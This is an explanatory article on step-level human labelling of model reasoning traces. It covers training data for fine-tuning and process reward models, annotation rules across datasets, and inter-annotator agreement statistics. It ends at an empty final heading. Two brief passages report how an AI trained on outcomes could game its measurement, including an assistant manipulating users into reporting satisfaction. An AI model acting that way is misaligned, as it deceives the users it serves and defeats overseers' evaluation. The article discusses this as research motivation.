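# Step-level human evaluation of reasoning traces as training data for fine-tuning and process reward models

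## What are reasoning traces, and how do models learn from them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On problems that take several steps, they tend to do better if they write out intermediate work before the answer. This intermediate work is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In step-level human evaluation, people read a trace and mark each step as right or wrong. Developers use these marks mainly to pick or repair the traces that a model learns to imitate, and to train a second model to do the marking.

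A small problem will serve for most of what follows. A box holds 4 rows of 6 pencils, and Mia takes out 5. How many pencils remain? A model might write:

1. Four rows of 6 pencils make 24 pencils.
2. 24 − 5 = 19.
3. The answer is 19.

Each line here is a step, a segment that an annotator or a program judges as a unit. Step boundaries are a matter of convention. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical step as a coherent move, such as a deduction or an intermediate conclusion, but also lists methods that count a single token or the whole response as a step. Researchers often set these boundaries by controlling the format. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study of step labelling, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) first trained their model to put each step on its own line so that software could split a solution easily.

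### Private reasoning and written solutions

In the founding studies of this field, published in 2022 and 2023, annotators read everything the model wrote to reach its answer. Current reasoning models usually produce two texts: private reasoning, in which the model may try several approaches and revise them, and a written solution, which the reader sees. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-5.5 and related models, says the private reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Customers pay for these tokens but can see only a summary of them, on request. Anthropic similarly hides the reasoning of Claude 5 and later models, which reason by default, and gives developers a summary only if they ask for one.

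Annotators have mostly labeled short written solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind experiment, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained on 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution. PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, averages about eleven. A person can read that many steps carefully, but it is harder to do the same for a reasoning trace of tens of thousands of tokens. When a developer withholds a model's raw reasoning, nobody outside the company can label it.

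Neither text is a record of the model's computation. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may happen in the numerical activity inside the network, which the written words need not represent.

### How training uses a trace

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. Developers take a model already trained to predict text, show it a problem with a finished trace, and adjust the model so that each token of the trace becomes more probable. If the trace contains "Four rows of 6 pencils make 24", the adjustment raises the probability of "24" after "Four rows of 6 pencils make". If the trace contained "26" instead, the same adjustment would raise the probability of "26". Plain SFT cannot mark a token as one to avoid, so any checking has to happen before training, when someone decides which traces to include.

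A reward model takes a problem and an attempted solution and returns a score. An outcome reward model (ORM) estimates whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the ORM returns a single probability, *p* = ORM(*q*, *x*), for a question *q* and a response *x*. The PRM returns a probability for each step *t*, *p*ₜ = PRM([*q*, *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁], *x*ₜ), where the brackets contain the question and all earlier steps.

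Suppose an attempt at the pencil problem begins "Four rows of 6 pencils make 26" and goes on to "26 − 5 = 21". A good ORM gives the whole attempt a low score, while a good PRM gives a low score to the first line, which shows the developer where the error began. The second line subtracts correctly from a wrong number, and annotation schemes differ on how to treat such lines. Training data for a PRM also take more work to produce. For an ORM, a developer samples many solutions and has a program compare their answers with the known answer. For a PRM, a person or an automated method must judge the steps.

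The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. If the three steps of a solution score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, the product is about 0.90. If the middle step scores 0.30 instead, the product falls to about 0.29, so one doubtful step can keep a solution from being selected. Best-of-N doesn't change the model that writes the solutions, but it requires extra computation at every use. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem, and Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860.

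Reinforcement learning (RL) scores attempts written by the model in training, called the policy, and updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version, group relative policy optimization. It takes a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy tries the pencil problem four times and two attempts reach 19. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get +1 and the failures get −1. In this version, every token in an attempt receives the same figure, so a careless line in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the sound lines around it.

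RL and fine-tuning overlap more than their names suggest. Uesato and colleagues used a form of RL called expert iteration, in which the policy generates many traces, a selection rule keeps the better ones, and ordinary SFT on those traces produces the next policy. One round of this is hard to tell apart from fine-tuning on a filtered dataset.

Developers usually apply these methods in a set order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe as SFT, then training a reward model on human preferences between responses, then RL against that reward model. Developers now also run RL with verifiable rewards, where a program computes the reward by checking an answer or running code. They can use step labels early in this pipeline, to choose traces for SFT, or later, to train a PRM. The PRM can then guide RL or, once the model is in use, best-of-N selection.

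### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives it feedback on its steps. For mathematics problems with known answers, outcome supervision takes almost no human effort because a program can check the answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate process supervision, so they paid people to label steps.

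Whether supervision is process-based or outcome-based depends on whether someone judges the steps or only the final answer, not on the training method. A model can write long traces and still receive only outcome supervision. SFT can be either kind. Uesato and colleagues count SFT on human-written traces as process-based, since a person vouched for the steps. But if a developer fine-tunes on model-written traces selected for their correct answers, nobody has checked the steps.

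One solution in Uesato and colleagues shows that a false step can still lead to a correct final answer. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times whenever he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every 2 days? The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct answer.

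Answers in this dataset are whole numbers, so the checking program only compares the model's number with the reference number. Both are 12, so the answer passes despite the false statement about days, because the multiplication beside it happens to be the one the problem needs. A person reading line by line would accept the first step and catch the false statement in the second.

The error also affects anything a developer builds on the answer check. A filter that keeps correct answers would put this solution into the SFT data. An ORM would train on it as an example of a correct solution, which Lightman and colleagues call a false positive. RL that rewards the final answer would make the model more likely to produce it, and the model that wrote it was trained this way. Uesato and colleagues chose the example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. They defined a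 separate measure for that, the trace error rate, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one incorrect step.

Someone who only wants the number of masks may reasonably not care about the steps. Uesato and colleagues consider final-answer checks adequate when the answer is easy to verify and is all the user needs. But the steps matter to a pupil trying to learn from the explanation. They also matter when a question has no answer key, because the reader then has to judge the answer mainly by its steps.

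### Two meanings of a good step

Calling a step "good" can mean that it is correct or that a solution containing it will probably end in the right answer. The two judgements are easy to confuse because both are numbers attached to a step.

The second line of the face-mask solution is incorrect, but it makes success likely because 12 is already on the page and the model only has to repeat it. A step can also be correct without helping. In the pencil problem, "24 is an even number" would be true but wouldn't bring the solution any closer to 19. On a hard problem, a weak model may write a flawless opening and still have little chance of finishing. A stronger model would have a better chance from the same opening, because the likelihood of success, unlike correctness, depends on which model continues the solution.

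What a reward model's scores mean depends on the labels it learns from. After each step of a partial solution, the ORM in Uesato and colleagues estimates the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer, while their PRM estimates whether the steps so far are correct. Lambert likewise notes that the labels PRMs traditionally learn from record whether a step is correct and do not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. But a PRM can also be trained to estimate the chance of eventual success. To produce the labels, a program has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer, with no human judging the step itself. People still call the resulting model a PRM because it scores each step, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which meaning its scores have.

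In school mathematics, the two meanings mostly agree. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels more often than with the answer-based labels it was trained on. They warn against generalising from this, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, but in other settings bad conduct can help produce a well-rated result. Their example is an assistant that manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

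### Where the idea came from

The case for supervising steps came out of work on AI safety. Ought, a research organisation that was working on machine learning for scientific literature review, set it out in *The spectrum* (April 2022). The paper observes that people often trust a result because they understand how it came about. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules that made up the plan, even though they had no record of earlier identical telescopes to consult. Ought argued that AI systems should earn trust in a similar way, for two reasons. The first was that for tasks such as long-range forecasting or policy, the outcome arrives too late to train on, if it arrives at all. The second was that a system that learns purely from measured outcomes will have an incentive to game the measurement once it is capable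 enough. Ought acknowledged contrary evidence from computer vision and language processing, where systems optimised end to end for results had beaten more structured designs.

That essay contained no experiment. Later in 2022, a DeepMind study co-led by Jon Uesato compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and found similar rates of correct final answers. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more human labels, and found that a PRM picked correct solutions more reliably than an ORM did. They tested only the reward models, using best-of-N selection, and deliberately did not go on to train the solution-writing model with RL.

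## What do annotators mark on each step?

To build PRM800K, OpenAI paid people to rate each line of a model's solutions as positive, neutral or negative. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems for high-school students. A screenshot of the annotator's view in Lightman and colleagues shows a question about an unknown fraction, with the correct answer, 14, in brackets. The model's lines appear below it, starting with "Let's call the numerator x". Lightman (2023) explained in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* that many of the annotators were doctoral students in mathematics or physics who wanted a job similar to a teaching assistant's.

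### One annotated solution

OpenAI published each annotated solution as a text record with named fields, and explains the format with an example. In it, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 20! (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 20) and 200,000, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. The usual method is to break both numbers into primes and multiply together the lower power of each shared prime. Since 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴, the answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴, or 40,000.

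The model wrote 16 steps and answered 320,000, which is impossible, because no factor of 200,000 can be larger than 200,000. The annotator rated the first three steps, using 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative:

1. The model wrote that it wanted the largest positive integer that divides both numbers. Rating: 0.
2. It proposed factoring both numbers into primes and looking for common ones. Rating: 0.
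3. It stated that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴. Rating: −1.

OpenAI comments on the first rating that the step isn't incorrect but makes no progress. The second rating is more debatable, since that step names the method the rest of the solution follows. The third step is false. Since 2⁵ × 10⁴ equals 320,000, the model had factored the wrong number, and it gave that same wrong number as its final answer.

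The record also contains four alternatives that the model might have written for the third step. The annotator gave −1 to one that repeats the false factorisation at greater length, and 0 to the other three. Of those three, one proposes a factor tree for 200,000 without drawing it, and two make nearly identical remarks about which numbers divide 20!. The annotator gave seven ratings in total, and none was positive.

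The record ends with the code "found_error", which means the annotator stopped because a step was wrong. If the annotator had reached a step that gave the correct answer, the code would have been "solution". Two other codes mark broken problems and problems the annotator gave up on. Nobody rated steps 4 to 16, although the first ten of these work out the prime factors of 20! without a mistake.

### What makes a step bad

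Annotators for PRM800K rated each step positive, neutral or negative. According to Lightman and colleagues, a neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it had to be easy to verify. A positive step also had to move the solution forward. Annotators rated everything else negative, so a negative rating does not always mean that a step is false.

OpenAI released its instructions to annotators along with the labels. For phase 2, the later and much larger part of the project, it told annotators that checking a step should take no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if they were rusty in that area of mathematics. If they felt they needed pencil and paper, they were to rate the step as bad, because the model had not explained it well enough. These rules keep the work quick and favour solutions that a reader can follow, but a PRM trained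 on the labels also learns to give lower scores to correct steps that are hard to check. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether a step is wrong or just hard to check.

The neutral rating is less precise. Lightman and colleagues describe it in the body of their paper as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading remark or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Their appendix defines a neutral step as a sound one that makes no progress, which is how the annotator used the rating in the example above. Under either description, researchers can decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad. But annotators will disagree about which steps are neutral. OpenAI's instructions give the example of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Working out the last digits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 provides useful evidence, but continuing without identifying the repeating pattern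 makes no progress. Annotators could reasonably switch from positive to neutral anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰.

Uesato and colleagues had given their annotators a simpler task the year before, which was to mark the first step with a major mistake, if any, in each solution to a grade-school problem. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the model had to undo it to reach the correct solution. The second condition covers bad plans, even when the step contains no false information. In the pencil problem, "Next, add the 5 pencils to the 24" is not false about the box, but the model has to abandon that plan to reach 19.

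OpenAI was more lenient than DeepMind towards plans that fail. Its instructions let annotators rate a step as good if a smart person might reasonably try it, even if it led nowhere, as long as that wasn't obvious at once. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how to recover from a failed attempt. Two careful annotators could therefore label the same step differently if one followed DeepMind's instructions and the other followed OpenAI's.

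The next two datasets are benchmarks, which researchers use to measure how well models find errors, and neither was designed as training data. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. Their annotators gave the position of the earliest error, or −1 if every step was correct. The guidelines name four types of error:

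- **Mathematical errors** are wrong calculations, algebra or uses of a formula.
- **Logical errors** include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions.
- **Conceptual errors** come from misunderstanding the problem or a mathematical idea.
- **Completeness errors** are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid.

Annotators could also use their own judgement about errors outside the list. Zheng and colleagues considered it intractable to classify errors by type, so they did not ask annotators to do this, and ProcessBench labels give a mistake's location without explaining it.

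*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter standard. It collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad problems, most of which require a proof or some other open-ended answer. Annotators judged all 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect and had to document every error, however minor. If a step used a known theorem, they checked that the theorem's assumptions held and that the model had applied its conclusion properly. If the model wrote that a second case followed by a similar argument, they had to confirm that it did.

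Omissions are awkward to label because there is no text to mark. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to label the claim that the omission undermines. If a whole proof misses a case, they mark its last step incorrect. If an intermediate result has the gap, they mark the step that states it incorrect, along with any later steps that rely on it. OpenAI had used a similar rule for final answers. Suppose a model solves *x*² + *x* = 0 by writing *x*(*x* + 1) = 0, noting that *x* + 1 = 0 if *x* is not 0, and answering *x* = −1. Nothing before the answer is false, so the annotator rates only the answer as bad, because it leaves out *x* = 0. Under these rules, the label may fall several steps after the place where the model should have dealt with the missing case.

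The table shows how much the four sets of rules differ when applied to the greatest-common-factor solution. Only the PRM800K row contains an annotator's actual labels; the other rows contain the labels that the rules would probably produce.

| Dataset | Steps 1–2 (goal and method) | Step 3 (false factorisation) | Steps 4–14 (factors of 20!, rule for combining) | Steps 15–16 (result using 2⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
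| Uesato and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| PRM800K | Neutral | Negative | No label | No label |
| ProcessBench | Correct | Earliest error | No label | No label |
| Hard2Verify | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

All four sets of rules pick out step 3. They disagree about the eleven sound steps that follow it.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Annotators can only label the steps they are shown, so the way a trace is split into steps partly determines what the labels mean. If a step is a long paragraph, one error gets the whole paragraph marked wrong, and the label shows only roughly where the error is. A step that is only a fragment may give the annotator nothing complete to judge.

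Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both split solutions at line breaks, so steps vary in how much they contain. In the greatest-common-factor solution, the first step only restates the question, while the last contains a multiplication and the final answer. Even a blank line can count as a step. In a solution about catching fish that Uesato and colleagues reproduce, the model left a blank line before its final answer. An annotator marked that line as the first incorrect step, although the researchers would have accepted the solution.

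The problem grew when Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve models. Models commonly separate steps with a double line break, but some used it so often that the pieces were logically incomplete, and others ran several arguments together in one long paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new double line breaks, without changing the words, so that each paragraph would contain one complete step.

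The model also changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution whose final answer had changed, but this check can miss a change in the middle of a solution. Such a change would do little harm to the benchmark, because the annotators judged the reformatted version, but it could distort estimates of how often the original model made mistakes. The reformatted steps also differ from models' raw output, so a PRM that scores reformatted steps accurately may do worse on raw output.

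Pandit and colleagues had the models that wrote the solutions divide them into steps. They prompted each model to write a detailed formal proof and enclose every step in a pair of tags. The model can then divide its argument at natural breaks, and nobody has to alter the text afterwards. But some models do this better than others, and the researchers had to filter out solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. The solutions they kept average about nine steps each, roughly as many as the Olympiad-level solutions in ProcessBench.

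### After the first error

In the flawed pencil solution, the second line, "26 − 5 = 21", subtracts correctly from the false total of 26. Annotators will accept this line if they judge it by itself and reject it if they judge it as part of the solution.

ProcessBench asks annotators only for the earliest error in a solution, because Zheng and colleagues found the correctness of later steps ambiguous or open to debate. In one sample record, for example, the problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and uses this to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The next step states that cos(−28°) = cos 28° because cosine is an even function. This is true, but it leads toward an answer of 28, and the correct answer is 152.

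Another reason Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake was to compare process and outcome supervision fairly. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback carry the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, outcome supervision shows that there is a mistake, and a first-error label adds only its location. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Stopping there also kept the human effort similar for both, since without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake.

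This saves work but loses information. In the greatest-common-factor solution, a PRM could have learned from ten sound steps about 20!, but they have no labels. It also limits how other researchers can use the data. When Zheng and colleagues compared existing datasets, they counted only 90 solutions in PRM800K as test cases for locating errors, because the labelled solutions from phase 2 of its test set end at the first error. A model could find that error just by choosing the last step.

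Uesato and colleagues didn't ask annotators about steps after the first major mistake either. They labelled every step before that mistake "correct" and labelled the mistake and everything after it "incorrect". They defined each label as describing the trace up to that point, so reading it as a judgement on the individual step is misleading. In the greatest-common-factor solution, for example, the model's true statement that 20! contains 18 factors of 2 would be labelled incorrect because of an unrelated error five steps earlier.

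Pandit and colleagues had annotators judge every step and reject only those that contained a mistake or depended on one. Annotators could not give credit for correct work that followed from an earlier wrong number, as school examiners often do under the practice of "error carried forward". The researchers chose this rule because a competition solution earns full marks only if all of it is correct. In a toy example from their instructions, a model writes that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps count as incorrect.

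Under this rule, annotators can still credit the sound work on 20!, but they have to trace what each step depends on, which takes time and judgement in a long proof. Of the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify, 780 are incorrect, but these are not 780 separate mistakes, because one early error can make many later steps incorrect.

Annotation software now supports both approaches. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the guide for a tool called Potato, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks on the first incorrect step. The program then marks all earlier steps correct and all later ones incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues did. In the other mode, the annotator rates each step separately, with an optional neutral button. The program stores a neutral rating as 0 and a skipped step as an empty value, so developers can tell the two apart. The guide suggests the first-error mode for people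 who assume that an error is unrecoverable. That assumption fails when a later step corrects the error.

### What annotators can see

Checking a solution is hard without knowing how the problem should be solved. Uesato and colleagues therefore showed annotators the reference solution from GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing annotators towards one path, but provided the final answer to help annotators notice their own misunderstandings.

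Zheng and colleagues found that even annotators with doctoral-level training hesitated on harder problems when they were unsure how to approach them, although they only had to find errors in a finished solution. The annotators reported that this affected both their speed and the quality of their work. The researchers then gave them reference solutions and answers, and explicitly told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step. Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions, but told annotators to treat them as examples of a valid approach, since an open-ended problem may have several.

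A reference solution probably helps more on harder problems, because annotators are less likely to solve those alone. But it can make an unfamiliar method look wrong. Knowing only the final answer also affects how annotators read a solution. If they know the answer is 40,000, they will keep checking a solution that ends in 320,000 until they find an error, and may read one that ends in 40,000 less suspiciously.

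Annotators in all four projects had a solution, an answer, or both, but on an unsolved problem they would normally have neither. Lightman argued that step labels suit proofs because an annotator can check each step without a final answer. He also acknowledged that harder mathematics requires annotators with more expertise, who are expensive and hard to find.

### Writing a better step, and why PRM800K changed

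Uesato and colleagues initially asked annotators to correct the mistaken step, since someone who has found a mistake may well know how to fix it. They had trouble explaining the task precisely enough. Some annotators wrote the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is a difficult order for a model that writes from left to right. Others kept too close to the reference solution even though the model had begun with a different, valid approach. Agreement between annotators was also harder to measure for written corrections than for labels, which the researchers could compare directly.

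OpenAI tried a version of the same idea in phase 1 of PRM800K. At each step of a solution, the model proposed several alternatives and the annotator rated each one positive, neutral or negative. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive alternative, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all the alternatives were negative, the annotator could write the next step.

The procedure was slow. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and annotators spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Some solutions got stuck in a series of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress, while others had one negative step after another and needed constant human help. Phase 1 yielded about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

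In phase 2, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance and ended each task at the first negative step. Annotators no longer wrote their own steps, and they rated alternatives only where the solution went wrong. OpenAI gave up some information with this change. The greatest-common-factor record, which comes from this phase, locates the model's error but contains no human correction and no positive alternative from which the model could have continued.

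OpenAI also became more selective about which solutions to label. A PRM learns little from obvious errors, so Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current best PRM. If such a solution is indeed wrong, the PRM must have misclassified at least one of its steps. In each of ten rounds, which they called generations, they sampled new solutions, ranked them with the PRM, sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to annotators and retrained the PRM on all the labels so far.

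Over both phases, they collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They then removed labels used only for quality control and labels from tasks that annotators could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The change in procedure also changed the mix of data. The share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2, while the share of correct steps rose from 58.6% to 74.1%. This is probably because phase 1 collected many rejected alternatives on the way to a correct answer, whereas a phase 2 solution usually contributed several correct steps before the error that ended the task.

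## How far can the annotators' labels be trusted?

Uesato and colleagues tested whether annotators could apply the labelling rules before they used anyone's labels. They asked candidates to find the first major mistake in model solutions where three of the researchers had already agreed on it. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right to pass, and only 21 of 91 did, although the problems were grade-school maths from GSM8K.

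A four-question test is weak evidence of an annotator's accuracy, because someone who labels only half of all solutions correctly still has a 31% chance of getting at least three right. The researchers therefore kept checking during the work by giving 20% of the training problems to two annotators, and they dropped anyone whose rate of agreement was below 75%. This removed 4 of the 21 people who had passed the test and 21% of the labelled data, and the number of annotated problems fell from 675 to 530. Disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong, but when the researchers read the disputed solutions, they found that the people they had dropped had typically made the error.

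Lightman and colleagues checked their annotators with gold questions, which are items with a known label. Before phase 2 of PRM800K, each annotator had to label 30 of them and match the researchers at least 75% of the time. In each of the ten rounds that followed, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 more into the ordinary work. They removed annotators whose scores on these questions fell too low, and used the common mistakes to write teaching material for the rest.

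A 75% pass mark is not demanding, since it admits people who disagree with the researchers on one question in four. In describing these checks, Lightman and colleagues don't say how many people failed or how often those who passed agreed with one another. Outsiders could calculate the agreement rate, because OpenAI gave the gold questions to every annotator and included the results in the released data.

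### What careful checking costs

The two benchmarks used better-qualified annotators, and more of them per solution. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level mathematical knowledge, required them to pass an examination and a tutorial, and assigned at least three of them to every solution. For Hard2Verify, the company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

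Pandit and colleagues began Hard2Verify with a pilot. They labelled three solutions themselves, discussed samples with the annotators and revised the instructions based on their feedback. In the main project, every solution was annotated once and reviewed three times. Annotation took 90 minutes per solution on average and review took 63, and the slowest solution needed up to four hours. These averages fit the researchers' total of "over 500" hours for 200 solutions only if the 63 minutes cover all three reviews, which gives 510 hours. Each review then took about 21 minutes, less than a quarter of the annotation time.

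The total works out to about 16 minutes for each of Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps. OpenAI's guideline for PRM800K was about 30 seconds per step. In the greatest-common-factor record, the annotator spent 278 seconds on seven ratings, or about 40 seconds each. Hard2Verify's problems are much harder, so the difference in time does not measure diligence. Nobody builds a large training set this way because 800,000 labels at 16 minutes each would take about 215,000 hours, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person.

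The labels in small benchmarks have been checked most thoroughly, while those in the large datasets used to train models have had lighter checks. Accurate expert labels in a benchmark therefore do not show that the labels in a training set are equally reliable.

### How often experts agree

ProcessBench has the most detailed published figures. Three annotators first labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, and accepted a label as soon as three people agreed on it. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous. The OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH collections have the hardest problems.

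| Source of the problem | Solutions labelled as having an error | Solutions labelled as having none |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Annotators agree less on harder problems, as expected. More surprisingly, a third of the faulty solutions to grade-school problems needed a fourth annotator, even though the annotators were experts and could see the reference solution.

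Part of the gap between the two columns comes from the task. Annotators who think a solution is sound all give the same answer, −1, but to agree, those who think it is faulty must also pick the same step, and the faulty solutions average between five and nine steps. Two annotators may both see that an argument fails, yet one marks the step that introduces a doubtful claim and the other marks the step that uses it. For many purposes this is a minor disagreement, but it counts in the table the same as a dispute over whether there is an error at all.

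Some labels also rest on a narrow majority. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 26.6% needed all five annotators, which means two of the five disagreed with the published label.

These rates leave out the solutions on which no three annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, almost all for this reason. The first three annotators were unanimous on about 66% of the remaining 3,400 solutions. Almost none of the discarded solutions had a unanimous vote, so the rate across all annotated solutions was probably closer to 46%.

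### What happens when researchers discard disputed solutions

Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also changes what the dataset measures. Suppose a program finds the first error correctly in 90% of clear cases and 60% of disputed ones. If 30% of solutions are disputed, its accuracy on all solutions is 81%, but it scores 90% on a benchmark that leaves out the disputed ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding solutions may have removed particularly hard problems, and that some of the labels they kept may still be wrong.

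If the same practice were applied to training data, a PRM would learn only from steps on which experts agreed, but it would still have to score steps on which they disagree when developers use it. A developer could instead keep the disputed steps and record the votes. If three out of five annotators accept a step, the PRM can learn to give it a score of about 0.6, which is more informative than a forced verdict or no label.

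Annotators can also agree and be wrong. In a few cases, they agreed that a solution had no errors even though its final answer was wrong. Unless the reference answer was incorrect, they had all missed an error. Zheng and colleagues also removed these solutions, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the Olympiad-level problems. The researchers could find them only because the final answers were wrong. If three experts overlook an error in a solution with the right answer, the solution enters the benchmark as correct.

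### Agreement that comes from chance

Raw agreement rates look higher when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 steps, and each marks 10 of them wrong:

| | Ben marks it wrong | Ben marks it right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana marks it wrong** | 4 | 6 |
| **Ana marks it right** | 6 | 84 |

The two annotators agree on 88 of the 100 steps, but they would have agreed on about 82 if each had marked 10 steps wrong at random. Both would have marked the same step wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

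Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An annotator who marks every step as right would agree with Ana 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The table shows Ana and Ben's weak agreement more directly. Of the 16 steps that at least one of them marked as wrong, they agreed on only 4.

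Uesato and colleagues obtained almost the same result with real annotators. To evaluate their finished models, they had two people judge whether the whole trace was correct in solutions with a correct final answer. The pairs agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. On the training problems, where annotators had to find the first incorrect step, agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.915. Correcting for chance makes little difference there because two people guessing at random would seldom pick the same step. The researchers note that the training figure is slightly inflated because they calculated it on the same duplicated problems they had used to drop unreliable annotators.

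Their explanation for the gap is that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a fairly clear mistake, while flaws in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. This matters for fine-tuning because a developer who wants good traces for a model to imitate will usually start from solutions with the right answer, and annotators found it hardest to agree about errors in those.

The ProcessBench table does not necessarily contradict this, although experts agreed much more often about sound solutions. The table sorts solutions by their final label, and a solution with a correct answer can appear in either column. It also gives raw agreement, which is naturally high where most people see nothing wrong.

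Disagreement between annotators can have a large effect on a published result. Uesato and colleagues report a trace error rate of 19.8%, averaged over the annotators, for a model trained only on final answers. The rate is 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators saw one and 31.7% if one annotator is enough, so when one rejected a trace, the other usually accepted it. Their model fine-tuned on human-written solutions had a rate of 11.4%, with a range from 4.8% to 18.0%. Its rate is lower whichever way errors are counted, so the comparison holds even though neither rate is precise. Their two best systems had rates of 3.4% and 3.8%, with ranges that overlap almost completely, so these labels can't show which was better.

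### Why a low kappa can mislead

Kappa depends on how common faulty traces are as well as on how accurate the annotators are. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of the faulty traces and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is about 0.72 if half of the traces are faulty, but about 0.41 if only 5% are. A kappa of 0.34 is therefore weaker evidence of bad annotation when most traces are sound than when half are faulty.

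The rejections themselves should still be treated with caution. Out of 1,000 traces with 50 faulty ones, each of these annotators would correctly reject 45 and wrongly reject about 48. More than half of their rejections would be mistakes, even though they judge about 95% of all traces correctly. Losing 48 good traces probably matters little to a developer who only wants clean traces for fine-tuning. The wrong rejections are a much more serious problem if the developer uses rejected traces to teach a PRM what an error looks like.

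Researchers can reduce this problem by asking a second annotator to check only the rejected traces, which in this example are 93 of the 1,000. If the second annotator has the same error rates and works independently, both annotators would reject about 40 of the faulty traces and only 2 of the sound ones. However, five more faulty traces would be accepted than with one annotator.

### From single steps to whole traces

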